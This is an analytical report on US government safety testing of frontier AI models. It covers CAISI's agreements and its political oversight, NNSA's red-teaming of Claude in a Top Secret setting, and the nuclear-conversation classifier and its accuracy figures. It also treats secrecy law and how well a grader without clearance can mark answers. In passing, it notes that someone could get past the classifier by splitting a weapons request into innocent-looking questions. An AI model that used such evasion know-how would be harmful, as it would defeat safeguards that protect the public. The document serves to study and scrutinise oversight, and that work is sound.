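CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the day after the Axios report. All three also had a stake in military sales. Google and xAI had received Pentagon awards in 2025, and Microsoft had held a share of a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract since 2022.

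NIST wrote that CAISI had renegotiated "previously announced partnerships" to match Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk identified these as the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with the institute in August 2024, while Nextgov/FCW took them to be earlier agreements with the three new partners. MeriTalk's reading fits NIST's wording better, because the 2024 agreements were public. On either reading, Lutnick's priorities as commerce secretary shaped the terms on which CAISI tests. Such political direction is ordinary, since most government offices follow their minister's priorities, but it would become a problem for CAISI's independence if it extended to the test results.

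The companies then give CAISI access to models before their release. CAISI can also assess models after release and do other research with the companies.

When developers supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, testers can see roughly what an attacker could get from the model after breaking its safeguards or stealing a copy.

Evaluators from other agencies may join the tests at this point. Nextgov/FCW reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but NIST wrote only that the agreements support such testing, so it is unclear how much takes place.

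The findings go to the government and to the developer, which may use them to improve its product. One stated aim is to give officials a clear understanding of what AI can do and of the state of international competition.

These arrangements could benefit a military customer even if the testing is honest. A Defense Department evaluator who takes part may see an unreleased model working without its usual refusals, months before an ordinary buyer could. That would help the department decide which supplier to favour, and NIST did not indicate that evaluators must keep what they learn from their colleagues in procurement. A developer also has a reason to impress an evaluator whose department might become a large customer, so a safety test could become a sales demonstration. The terms leave this possibility open, but no one has reported that it has happened.

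CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not break the total down by developer, subject, or participating agency, so outsiders cannot tell whether military evaluators joined two of the tests or nearly all of them.

### What the public learns, and from whom

Within six days, the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported for Reuters on 11 May that the link first produced an error message and later redirected readers to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal. The Next Web reported in *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* that CAISI's site did not then include details of the testing arrangement, and that the deletion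 did not necessarily mean the programme had ended. Neither outlet reported that Commerce restored the page, and it remains unclear whether it ever did.

The Next Web interpreted the deletion as a sign of disagreement inside the government. It also reported that several federal officials had questioned early access to frontier models, because foreign spies might target any government office that held them. Either could explain the deletion, but so could a careless website change. The deletion had no known effect on how CAISI ran its tests, but for a time the public could not read the official account of promises the companies had made publicly.

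The more serious loss of public disclosure came in June, when administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to the Wall Street Journal as summarised by Gizmodo. Companies have still disclosed some findings. During the summer, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's new models because of their offensive cyber abilities, then lifted the controls after about two weeks. Mitchell quoted Anthropic as saying that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". That account may be accurate, but it came from the company that gained most from the finding, and readers had no CAISI report to compare it with.

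The episode also shows how close the tester is to a regulator, since CAISI's parent department used export law to restrict the models. A CAISI scientist who found a model dangerous or safe would be contributing to a decision by the secretary who sets the centre's priorities.

In October, Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, the first product of its February 2025 research agreement with the centre. DualChem has 600 questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

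Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject, but he did not name the agency. Chemical weapons were already on Lutnick's list, which could explain the choice without a request from the Pentagon. Fenkell also said that Scale kept the data private so that developers could not train their models on the questions. This makes the test more reliable, and Scale could still publish the overall scores.

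### Changes of director

In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, and dropped him within days. A department official told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report, officials removed Burns after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. That account is compatible with the department's statement, which gave no real reason.

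Burns's recent employment at Anthropic was a reasonable argument for keeping him away from the government's tests of the company, since he might have favoured it or treated it too harshly to avoid seeming biased. But Commerce almost certainly knew who his last employer was when it selected him, and it could have had someone else oversee Anthropic's tests. The timing suggests a political motive, because Anthropic was already in dispute with the administration and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply-chain risk.

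Of all the changes at the centre, this one comes closest to showing a military customer's influence. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic probably helped make Burns unacceptable, and without it Burns might have kept the job. But the White House reportedly made the decision, and none of these accounts mentions a request from the Pentagon.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took the post instead. He resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, but in its April statement the department had called him the next director without mentioning that. Fall left not long after the export controls on Anthropic, but no published account connects the two.

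Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, became acting director. He had been sworn in as head of NIST only on 30 June and kept that job. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, according to the Associated Press report on ABC News.

Frequent changes of leadership can weaken a testing body even if no one intends it. A director with a secure post can refuse to drop an awkward test or insist that colleagues hear a bad result. An acting director who also runs the rest of NIST has less time to do this, and Burns's removal gave any successor a reason to be careful. The centre is therefore less able to resist pressure from anyone, including its military partners, though people in Commerce and the White House made the changes.

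### Reporting to the White House

The White House began helping to run the centre around the time of Burns's removal. According to a senior Commerce official cited by The Information, around April Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage it jointly with him: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised The Information's report on 12 October, also said that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to both men.

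A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. The Commerce official's account, in which Lutnick issued the invitation, reflects better on Commerce. In both accounts, the White House has a role in managing the centre.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals. This may be the same arrangement The Information described or a looser one covering more people. Anonymous sources deserve some caution, but there is little doubt about the general direction, because a White House official had already defended the move in October.

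The informality is itself a problem. On paper the centre still belongs to NIST, and Raman is in charge. If a White House official informally asked staff to postpone a test or rewrite a conclusion, a court or congressional committee might find no document recording the request. Raman could truthfully tell Congress that he had given no such instruction.

The White House also has a stake in the results. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact in September, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor them. A public finding that one of the companies had released a dangerous model would reflect badly on that policy.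 Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry.

Defenders of the move reasonably argue that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. An office with $10 million and no permanent head is easy to ignore, and a warning about a dangerous model is of little use unless it reaches someone who can act on it. The export controls also show that this administration is sometimes willing to act against a developer. But staff could brief the White House on their findings without taking instructions from it, so the benefits don't require a new line of command.

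All of this is evidence of political direction over management, but it does not show that a test result changed, and neither news report describes one that did. It is even weaker evidence about military customers, because Kratsios and Cairncross run policy offices that do not buy models for the armed forces. Cairncross's office did discuss the Pentagon-led testing plan, and it later asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their reviews. He has therefore had a part in deciding who tests models in the US and the UK. He could use that position to help the Pentagon or the NSA, or equally to limit them.

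### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, between the renaming and the reports about the White House, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its other members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). CBS News reported that he had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before.

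No public document puts CAISSI under the Force. The three officials in The Information's report were to answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, and the reported line of command does not include Clayton. CAISSI is connected to the Force more loosely, because Clayton's job is to coordinate all of the government's work on AI and CAISSI does part of that work. When the Associated Press asked about CAISSI in November, the White House did not answer its specific questions and replied with a statement about the Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

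Clayton is also director of national intelligence and oversees the American intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which reportedly uses Mythos Preview. Kratsios and Cairncross can direct the centre only as policymakers, but Clayton could instruct it as a policymaker, as the head of a group of customers, or as both. An outsider would find it very hard to tell which. So far no one has reported that he has given the centre any instruction.

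## Nuclear testing of Claude by the National Nuclear Security Administration

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is much closer to a military customer than CAISI is. It has tested Claude, and it oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories, one of which has made Claude available to everyone who works there. Anthropic has described in some detail a filter that resulted from the tests, but neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published what the tests found.

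### Red-teaming in a Top Secret environment

In November 2024, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* revealed that NNSA had begun red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet that April. NNSA specialists checked whether people could misuse the model to develop nuclear weapons. They worked on computers approved for Top Secret information, partly because graders need secret knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. Anthropic believed no one had used a frontier model in a Top Secret environment before.

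This first phase was a pilot that would run until February 2025 and include a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic later said its formal partnership with NNSA began in February 2024, so they probably agreed to it about two months before testing started. In October 2024, when the pilot was already under way, President Biden gave it official backing by telling the Energy Department and other agencies to carry out AI safety tests in classified settings.

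Anthropic did not disclose the findings but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. A week before the Axios report, it had begun a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. Anthropic was therefore looking for national-security customers while a national-security agency tested its model, which gave it a commercial reason to want its work with that agency to go well.

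### How Anthropic and NNSA built the classifier

After a year of red-teaming, the partners started work on a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories. This one separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic announced it in August 2025 and compared it to an email spam filter.

Much of what NNSA's testers had learned was secret, so the agency used the red-teaming to write a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic's teams turned the list into a classifier that runs during conversations.

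Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations, and NNSA could not release classified material, so the partners then tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated these from NNSA's example prompts, making some concerning and some benign. There were more than 300 in total, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the partners repeated the process.

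In the preliminary test that Anthropic reported, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

NNSA's check makes these figures more credible than a company's own would be, since Anthropic's staff could not have judged every borderline question about weapons. But NNSA also helped build the classifier, so it was not an outside examiner. Anthropic did not report whether the final figures came from fresh prompts or from ones the partners had already used to improve the classifier, which would inflate the results.

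### What the accuracy figures measure

The figures measure how well the classifier sorts conversations, not how much Claude helps someone who is trying to make a weapon. A classifier could catch 95% of dangerous questions whether Claude contained a great deal of information about bomb design or almost none. According to AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Heidy Khlaaf has called the project security theatre on the assumption that Claude contains almost none.

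The absence of false alarms is also limited evidence of the classifier's accuracy, because the benign sample was small. The classifier missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts, and those misses were 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts were concerning (3.8 / 5.2). If there were roughly 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign.

If the classifier's true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance that it raises no false alarms on *n* independent benign prompts is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*. So a result of no false alarms on 80 prompts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of nearly 4%.

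Even a low false-alarm rate matters when concerning conversations are very rare. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes 10 million conversations, of which one in 100,000 is concerning, and a classifier that detects 95% of those. The classifier therefore flags 95 of the 100 concerning conversations.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
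| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | about 100,000 | about 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | about 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |

The top row is probably too pessimistic for Claude's ordinary traffic, since most conversations have nothing to do with nuclear physics and the classifier should seldom flag those. Harmless conversations about weapons are harder to classify. Soon after Anthropic began running the classifier on a portion of real traffic, it found that the classifier was wrongly flagging conversations about events in the Middle East that had brought nuclear weapons into the news. A second system, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. A second step like this can make a noisy classifier useful, because the first step only has to reduce the number of conversations that need closer review.

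Anthropic also reported that the classifier caught deliberately worrying prompts sent to Claude by some of its own red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was running. This is modest evidence, because openly worrying prompts are the easiest to catch. Someone seeking help with a weapon would more likely split the request into innocent-looking questions. Anthropic acknowledged that its artificial prompts had been clear examples and that real traffic was more complex. It said the classifier still performed well on real traffic, but gave no detection rate or number of flags.

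### What Anthropic's system cards report

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, published with the model to describe its abilities and safety tests, covers nuclear and radiological risk in a single paragraph. Anthropic wrote that it did not test for these risks itself and relied on its partnership with NNSA. It did not publish the results, and NNSA shared only "high-level metrics and guidance" with the company.

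The same card describes a biological weapons trial in enough detail for readers to dispute Anthropic's interpretation, but its nuclear paragraph gives no score, threshold or conclusion. In the biological trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic set the thresholds in advance and noted that every participant's plan contained critical failures.

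Anthropic repeated the paragraph almost word for word in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic also judged that the model had not reached the company's next danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its summary of that judgement cited only evidence about biology. NNSA's private guidance may well have supported the nuclear part of the judgement, but Anthropic did not explain how.

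Anthropic's May 2025 safety policy set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 2 April 2026, sets them only for chemical and biological weapons. The change probably came with the previous version, of 24 February, because GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes that version's weapons thresholds as covering only those two. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, has sections on chemical and biological risks but none on nuclear risk. In September, the opening summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 listed biology and cybersecurity as examples of areas with extra safeguards.

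Public disclosure shrank from very little to almost nothing. Until February 2026, readers could at least learn from each of these cards that a nuclear testing partnership existed. None of this establishes that NNSA stopped testing Claude or that Anthropic switched off the classifier.

| Subject | Public | Not public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | Starting date, two of the models, the Top Secret setting | Questions, answers, scores and number of testers |
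| Warning signs | That NNSA wrote a list Anthropic could read | The list |
| Classifier | How the partners built it, and three accuracy figures | The test prompts and the number of real conversations flagged |
| Claude's nuclear ability | No result for any model | NNSA's detailed findings, and the general ones it gave Anthropic |

UK AISI and CAISI both share findings with the developer, but NNSA keeps most of its findings from both Anthropic and the public. This secrecy protects NNSA's independence in one respect, since a company can hardly dispute grades it never sees. It also prevents the only outside party with a strong interest in catching a mistake from checking those findings.

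### Whether NNSA tests other developers' models

Anthropic planned to share its approach to the classifier through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other developers could easily adopt it. It is unclear whether any have done so.

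Among Anthropic's rivals, OpenAI has the most visible relationship with the weapons laboratories. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico announced an agreement to use OpenAI's models and mentioned earlier joint projects that had improved AI safety. The announcement shows some cooperation on safety, but it does not establish that NNSA had red-teamed OpenAI's models for nuclear knowledge, as it had done with Claude.

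NNSA's experts could also get access to other companies' models through the TRAINS taskforce, which includes the Energy Department. CAISI has not said publicly which of its evaluations covered nuclear risk.

### AI at the weapons laboratories

NNSA has three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear parts of warheads, and Sandia engineers most of the other parts. Contractors run all three for NNSA.

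Livermore is the clearest case of a laboratory that uses the model NNSA tested. In July 2025, the month before the classifier announcement, the laboratory extended Claude for Enterprise, a version of Claude for organisations, to its entire staff. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* put the staff at about 10,000 people and listed nuclear deterrence, energy and materials science among the research fields Claude would support. Washington Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude for Enterprise expands deployment at Lawrence Livermore* (2025) reported that scientists would use it to digest large datasets and generate hypotheses.

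At such a laboratory, "nuclear deterrence" can mean the physics of warheads, but it also covers writing ordinary software and studying metals. The announcement therefore shows that Claude was available for weapons-related research, but not that anyone used it to design a weapon.

The evidence about weapons work is more specific for OpenAI. On 28 August 2025, NNSA (2025) announced that OpenAI's latest reasoning models were running on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3. Researchers at all three weapons laboratories share Venado.

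Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reported that researchers were using Venado to study how plutonium ages, as part of research for the US nuclear stockpile. Ageing could affect whether an old warhead still works as designed. ExecutiveGov also listed research on guardrails against biological threats. When OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their agreement, they emphasised the more peaceful aims of reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game*. The two descriptions are compatible, since the laboratories work on both weapons and non-proliferation, but the stockpile research is what makes NNSA a military customer.

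A later project called Aires Tide brings together the three laboratories and the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes non-nuclear parts for warheads. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes the project as combining expertise in design, manufacturing and flight testing. It is unclear whether Aires Tide uses Claude, an OpenAI model or the laboratories' own systems.

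Claude's status at Livermore is uncertain. After President Trump told agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its products (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

### Whether the testers are separate from the users

No public source establishes whether the people who tested Claude are organisationally separate from those who use it, though there is some evidence on each side.

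Wendin Smith, NNSA's head of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, spoke for the agency about the tests in 2024. Her office works to stop terrorists and other states from obtaining nuclear weapons, while NNSA's Defense Programs office manages the American stockpile. If Smith's office ran the tests, the testers and the weapons programme reported to different officials below the head of NNSA. Anthropic described the red-teamers as NNSA staff, which taken literally means federal employees, not the scientists who work for contractors at Livermore or Los Alamos.

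But Anthropic also credited the Energy Department's national laboratories with helping to develop the classifier. The weapons laboratories are a likely source of people who know which questions would help a bomb designer. A Livermore physicist could have advised on the warning signs and used Claude for research in the same week. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has described a rule against someone doing both, or named the laboratories and offices that took part.

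The two activities were also close in time and purpose. In early 2025, while NNSA's red-teaming continued, the Energy Department held an event for scientists from several national laboratories to evaluate frontier models for research and national-security uses. Anthropic entered Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to FedScoop, the expansion at Livermore followed a pilot there and an event for scientists that March. These trials resembled a buyer's checks more than a safety test, because they concerned what Claude could do for the laboratories.

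Axios described the NNSA partnership as an effort to find ways to deploy Claude safely in Top Secret environments. If so, the red-teaming would also have served the government as a customer. In its own account, Anthropic mentions only the risk of nuclear proliferation. In a later announcement about scientific work with the Energy Department, however, Anthropic presented safety testing and supply as parts of one partnership, listing the classifier and the Livermore expansion together as past projects.

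Being a customer would not obviously make NNSA lenient. If its testers found that Claude knew too much about weapons, the natural remedy would be tighter filters for the public, and the laboratories could ask for a less restricted copy on their own networks. NNSA's interest as a customer might therefore favour strictness. Its mission of preventing proliferation is also a reason to be strict.

Leniency is more plausible in the list of warning signs. Scientists who study plutonium ask questions that would look alarming from anyone else, so a broad list could interrupt their work if Anthropic applied the classifier to laboratory accounts. A laboratory adviser would then have a reason to keep the list narrow. Anthropic could remove that reason by exempting those accounts, but it has not disclosed whether it does. No published evidence shows that anyone narrowed the list for the laboratories'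 convenience, but the list is not public, so outsiders could not tell if someone had.

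## Classified knowledge as a condition of valid nuclear and radiological tests

US law lets NNSA publish little of what it learned about Claude. The same law prevents almost everyone outside the nuclear weapons programme from holding the correct answers to a serious nuclear test. Testers without those answers can still check whether a model refuses dangerous requests and whether it has mastered the nuclear physics that universities teach. A model that fails at university physics is unlikely to solve the harder problems that weapon designers keep secret, so an open test can clear a weak model. Today's frontier models would probably pass such a test, but passing would not show whether they can solve the secret problems. Testing that requires someone who knows the answers to those problems.

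### Restricted Data

In the United States, nuclear-weapons information is secret from the start, whereas most other secret information becomes so only when an official decides to classify it. Congress created Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. According to *Security Classification of Information*, the act continued the strict controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Restricted Data now covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), new information that fits this definition counts as secret until the Energy Department's classification office decides otherwise.

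Lawyers call such information "born secret". According to a 1979 government brief quoted in the New York Law Journal, Congress made the rule so that no one would disclose sensitive information before the United States had a chance to assess it. The government argued that the rule also covered a writer's original work.

The definition of Restricted Data depends on what the information is about, so it can cover something a physicist worked out from textbooks, and it has no exemption for machines. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model giving instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced them together from public sources. They suggest that the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, could also be secret. This is more likely if the developer has published the weights, because the developer can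 then no longer filter the model's answers.

Criminal liability is narrower. The act punishes people who communicate or receive Restricted Data if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson warn that a developer that has publicly discussed the nuclear risks of its models might struggle to deny that it had reason to believe this. If they are right, the law gives developers an incentive to publish less about those risks.

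### Why a developer cannot write the answer key

An AI company could write nuclear questions from textbooks, but its staff would not know which published account of a secret step was correct. Asking people with access to Restricted Data would not help, because another part of the eCFR rules forbids them to confirm the accuracy of anything in the open literature that they suspect is still secret. The rule applies even to leaked information, because a leak does not declassify it.

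If the company got the answers right anyway, it would probably have created Restricted Data, which it could lawfully keep only with cleared staff and approved storage. The Energy Department said in the Federal Register (2018) that very few private organisations have access to such information. They include holders of special permits and firms that work with isotope separation, the technology used to enrich uranium. An AI developer could seek permission too, but its cleared employees could not explain a bad result to the uncleared colleagues who train the model.

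The rules also make private testing slow. When someone in the United States generates nuclear information without a government contract, only the energy secretary or the deputy secretary can rule that it is Restricted Data, and they must do so personally and in writing. A company whose model produced thousands of borderline answers could hardly expect a ruling on each one. When NNSA runs the test, trained staff can presumably classify the answers from existing guides, which makes testing inside the government much more practical.

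### What an uncleared grader gets wrong

Grading without classified knowledge can lead to more errors, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to questions about a step that only cleared experts know, and 10 of the answers are correct. An uncleared grader, judging by what sounds plausible, recognises 4 of the 10 correct answers and mistakenly marks 15 of the 90 wrong answers as correct. A cleared grader, who can also make mistakes, recognises 9 correct answers and mistakenly marks 2 wrong ones as correct.

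| | Uncleared grader | Cleared grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers missed | 6 of 10 (60%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| False alarms | 15 of 90 (17%) | 2 of 90 (2%) |
| Total flagged | 19 | 11 |
| Share of flags that are right | 21% | 82% |

The uncleared grader misses most of the dangerous answers, yet makes the model look almost twice as dangerous as it is. A developer that relied on these grades would block 15 harmless answers and leave six dangerous ones available.

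The uncleared grader is also bad at detecting change. Suppose a newer model gives 30 correct answers out of 100 and both graders make errors at the same rates as before. The cleared grader now flags about 29 answers, up from 11. The uncleared grader flags about 24, up from 19, so a threefold increase in correct answers looks like an increase of about a quarter.

If *p* is the true share of dangerous answers, *s* the share of those that the grader recognises, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the grader flags a share equal to *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*. When *p* rises by one percentage point, the flagged share rises by *s* − *f* points, which is 0.88 for the cleared grader and 0.23 for the uncleared one. If *s* and *f* were equal, the flagged share would not depend on how many of the model's answers were dangerous.

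A cleared agency could in principle tell an uncleared tester its values of *s* and *f* without revealing which answers were correct, but the tester could make only a poor estimate of the true figure from them. With 19 flags, the estimate would be (0.19 − 0.167) / 0.233, or about 10%. With only 100 answers, chance could easily raise the number of flags from 19 to 23, which would raise the estimate to 27%. The error rates might also be different for a newer model whose wrong answers sounded more convincing.

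### Radiological weapons need less secrecy

A radiological weapon, such as a "dirty bomb", scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Hospitals and industry routinely use radioactive sources, and much of what a tester would need to know is in the open literature on medicine and radiation safety. An attacker's main obstacle is getting enough material.

The secrecy rules partly reflect this difference. eCFR's *What are the classification and declassification presumptions?* lists detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing nuclear material as generally secret, and basic science, medicine, and information solely about health and safety as generally open. A radioactive source in a hospital is usually neither a weapon nor special nuclear material, so most knowledge about it falls outside Restricted Data. Some related information, such as a site's security arrangements,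 can be secret for other reasons.

An uncleared radiation scientist could therefore grade most radiological questions well. Testers might still withhold the questions to avoid helping an attacker, as UK AISI does for its high-risk tasks, but they could publish overall scores without revealing a weapon design. The public information about Claude does not separate nuclear from radiological testing, although the case for secrecy is strong for nuclear tests and much weaker for radiological ones. In 2024, Axios quoted a statement about testing for "nuclear or radiological risks", and Anthropic's system cards cover both in the paragraph that refers readers to NNSA.

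### Can a model reveal a secret it never read?

In *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (Gault, 2025), Heidy Khlaaf doubts that Claude has any nuclear secrets to protect. According to the AI Now Institute's summary, she argues that Anthropic's classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, because a language model is only as good as its training data.

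Khlaaf is right that a model cannot reproduce a document that was not in its training data. But her conclusion holds only if that data contains no leaked secrets and the model cannot infer secrets from public facts. The first condition is hard to guarantee, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text and staff without security clearances cannot recognise nuclear secrets to remove them. The government has also released secrets by accident, as in 1979, when a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a mistakenly declassified report with details of hydrogen bombs on the shelves of the Los Alamos library.

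The best evidence on the second condition comes from the Nth Country Experiment, which Lawrence Livermore began in 1964 to find out whether a country with limited resources could design a nuclear weapon without secret information. Two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates started the work, and a third joined later. They used only unclassified publications and unclassified technical support, including computers. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified records, reports that they finished a credible design for a plutonium bomb after about three person-years of work. A weapons designer at Livermore later told one of them that the bomb's explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima's.

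The laboratory tried to keep its own knowledge out of the experiment. The physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". They received security clearances because any design they produced would be secret as soon as it existed, not to let them read secret documents. Decades later, Energy Department reviewers still withheld the list of public sources the physicists had used.

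The experiment refutes the general claim that only someone who has seen nuclear secrets can produce them, but it is weaker evidence about Claude. James Frank, the Livermore designer who edited the report, thought that three arbitrarily chosen physicists would not have succeeded, and ranked these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The physicists noted possible security leaks in the open literature and at the laboratory, so they may not have worked everything out themselves. They also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without an explosive test.

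The *Progressive* case of 1979 involved someone with much less training. Howard Morland, a journalist with no clearance who had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, spent six months visiting nuclear facilities and interviewing people for an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. When *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, prepared to publish it, the Energy Department went to court. Robert Warren, the federal judge who heard the case, issued a temporary order against publication on 9 March (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*) and replaced it with a longer injunction on 28 March.

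The government conceded that much of Morland's material was public. Zhang and Henderson recount that it saw the danger in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A language model could similarly combine facts from thousands of documents that no single reader had put together. So the government has argued in court for the premise that Khlaaf's critics need, which is that combining facts can be dangerous even when many of them are public.

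Khlaaf's supporters can also cite the case. Morland interviewed people who worked in the weapons programme, and one of them may have accidentally revealed something. A model trained on published text could not benefit from such a disclosure in the same way. He also explained how the weapon works in far less detail than a factory would need to build one. A government laboratory employee said in a sworn statement filed by the defence that any competent physicist could derive the information from an encyclopedia article. If so, Morland had revealed very little. The courts never settled the question. Other newspapers published the information, the government gave up, and the magazine printed the article that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

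The two episodes show that Khlaaf's argument cannot rule out the risk in advance. She may well have been right about Claude 3 Sonnet, the first model NNSA tested, which could not have worked on a problem for anything close to three person-years, but her argument weakens as models handle longer tasks.

Khlaaf could instead argue that a secret design is not enough to make a bomb, a claim with more support from the history. The National Security Archive considers access to plutonium or enriched uranium the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. The Nth Country report put a typical cost for the plutonium facilities at $60 million in 1960s money, plus about $10 million a year to run them. Frank stressed that understanding is much harder to transfer than documents, because weapon designers rely on skills learned through practice. A model could therefore reveal real secrets and still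 give a terrorist group little uplift. It might give more to a government that already had the material and the engineers.

### Partial substitutes for a classified test

One substitute is to test similar skills with unclassified proxy questions, such as published problems in shock physics or reactor engineering. Any developer can use these at low cost. But they are useful only if models that do well on them also do well on the classified steps, and only someone with the classified answers can check that. A cleared agency could run several models on both sets of questions and publish how closely the scores agreed. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published such a comparison. The artificial prompts they used for the classifier tested only the classifier.

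Cleared graders could instead mark the real test and release only a verdict, but a verdict can give away a secret. In the *Progressive* case, a government witness swore that the article contained "a significant amount of information" that was properly secret, according to excerpts in *The United States vs. The Progressive*. Scientists at another government laboratory complained to a senator that the government had, in effect, confirmed that Morland's design was broadly correct. The Nth Country committee had put everything in writing to avoid the same problem.

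The number of verdicts matters as well as their content. If graders judged each answer separately, someone could submit variations of an answer and learn from each yes or no. Twenty such replies are enough, in principle, to pick out one possibility from about a million (2<sup>20</sup>). A single pass or fail for the whole test reveals far less, but it also gives the developer less help in fixing the model.

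Indicator lists, like the one NNSA wrote for Anthropic, give the developer more information. But such a list has to omit any indicator that would reveal a secret, and the developer cannot tell how much has been omitted. A filter based on the list may therefore be weakest on the most sensitive questions.

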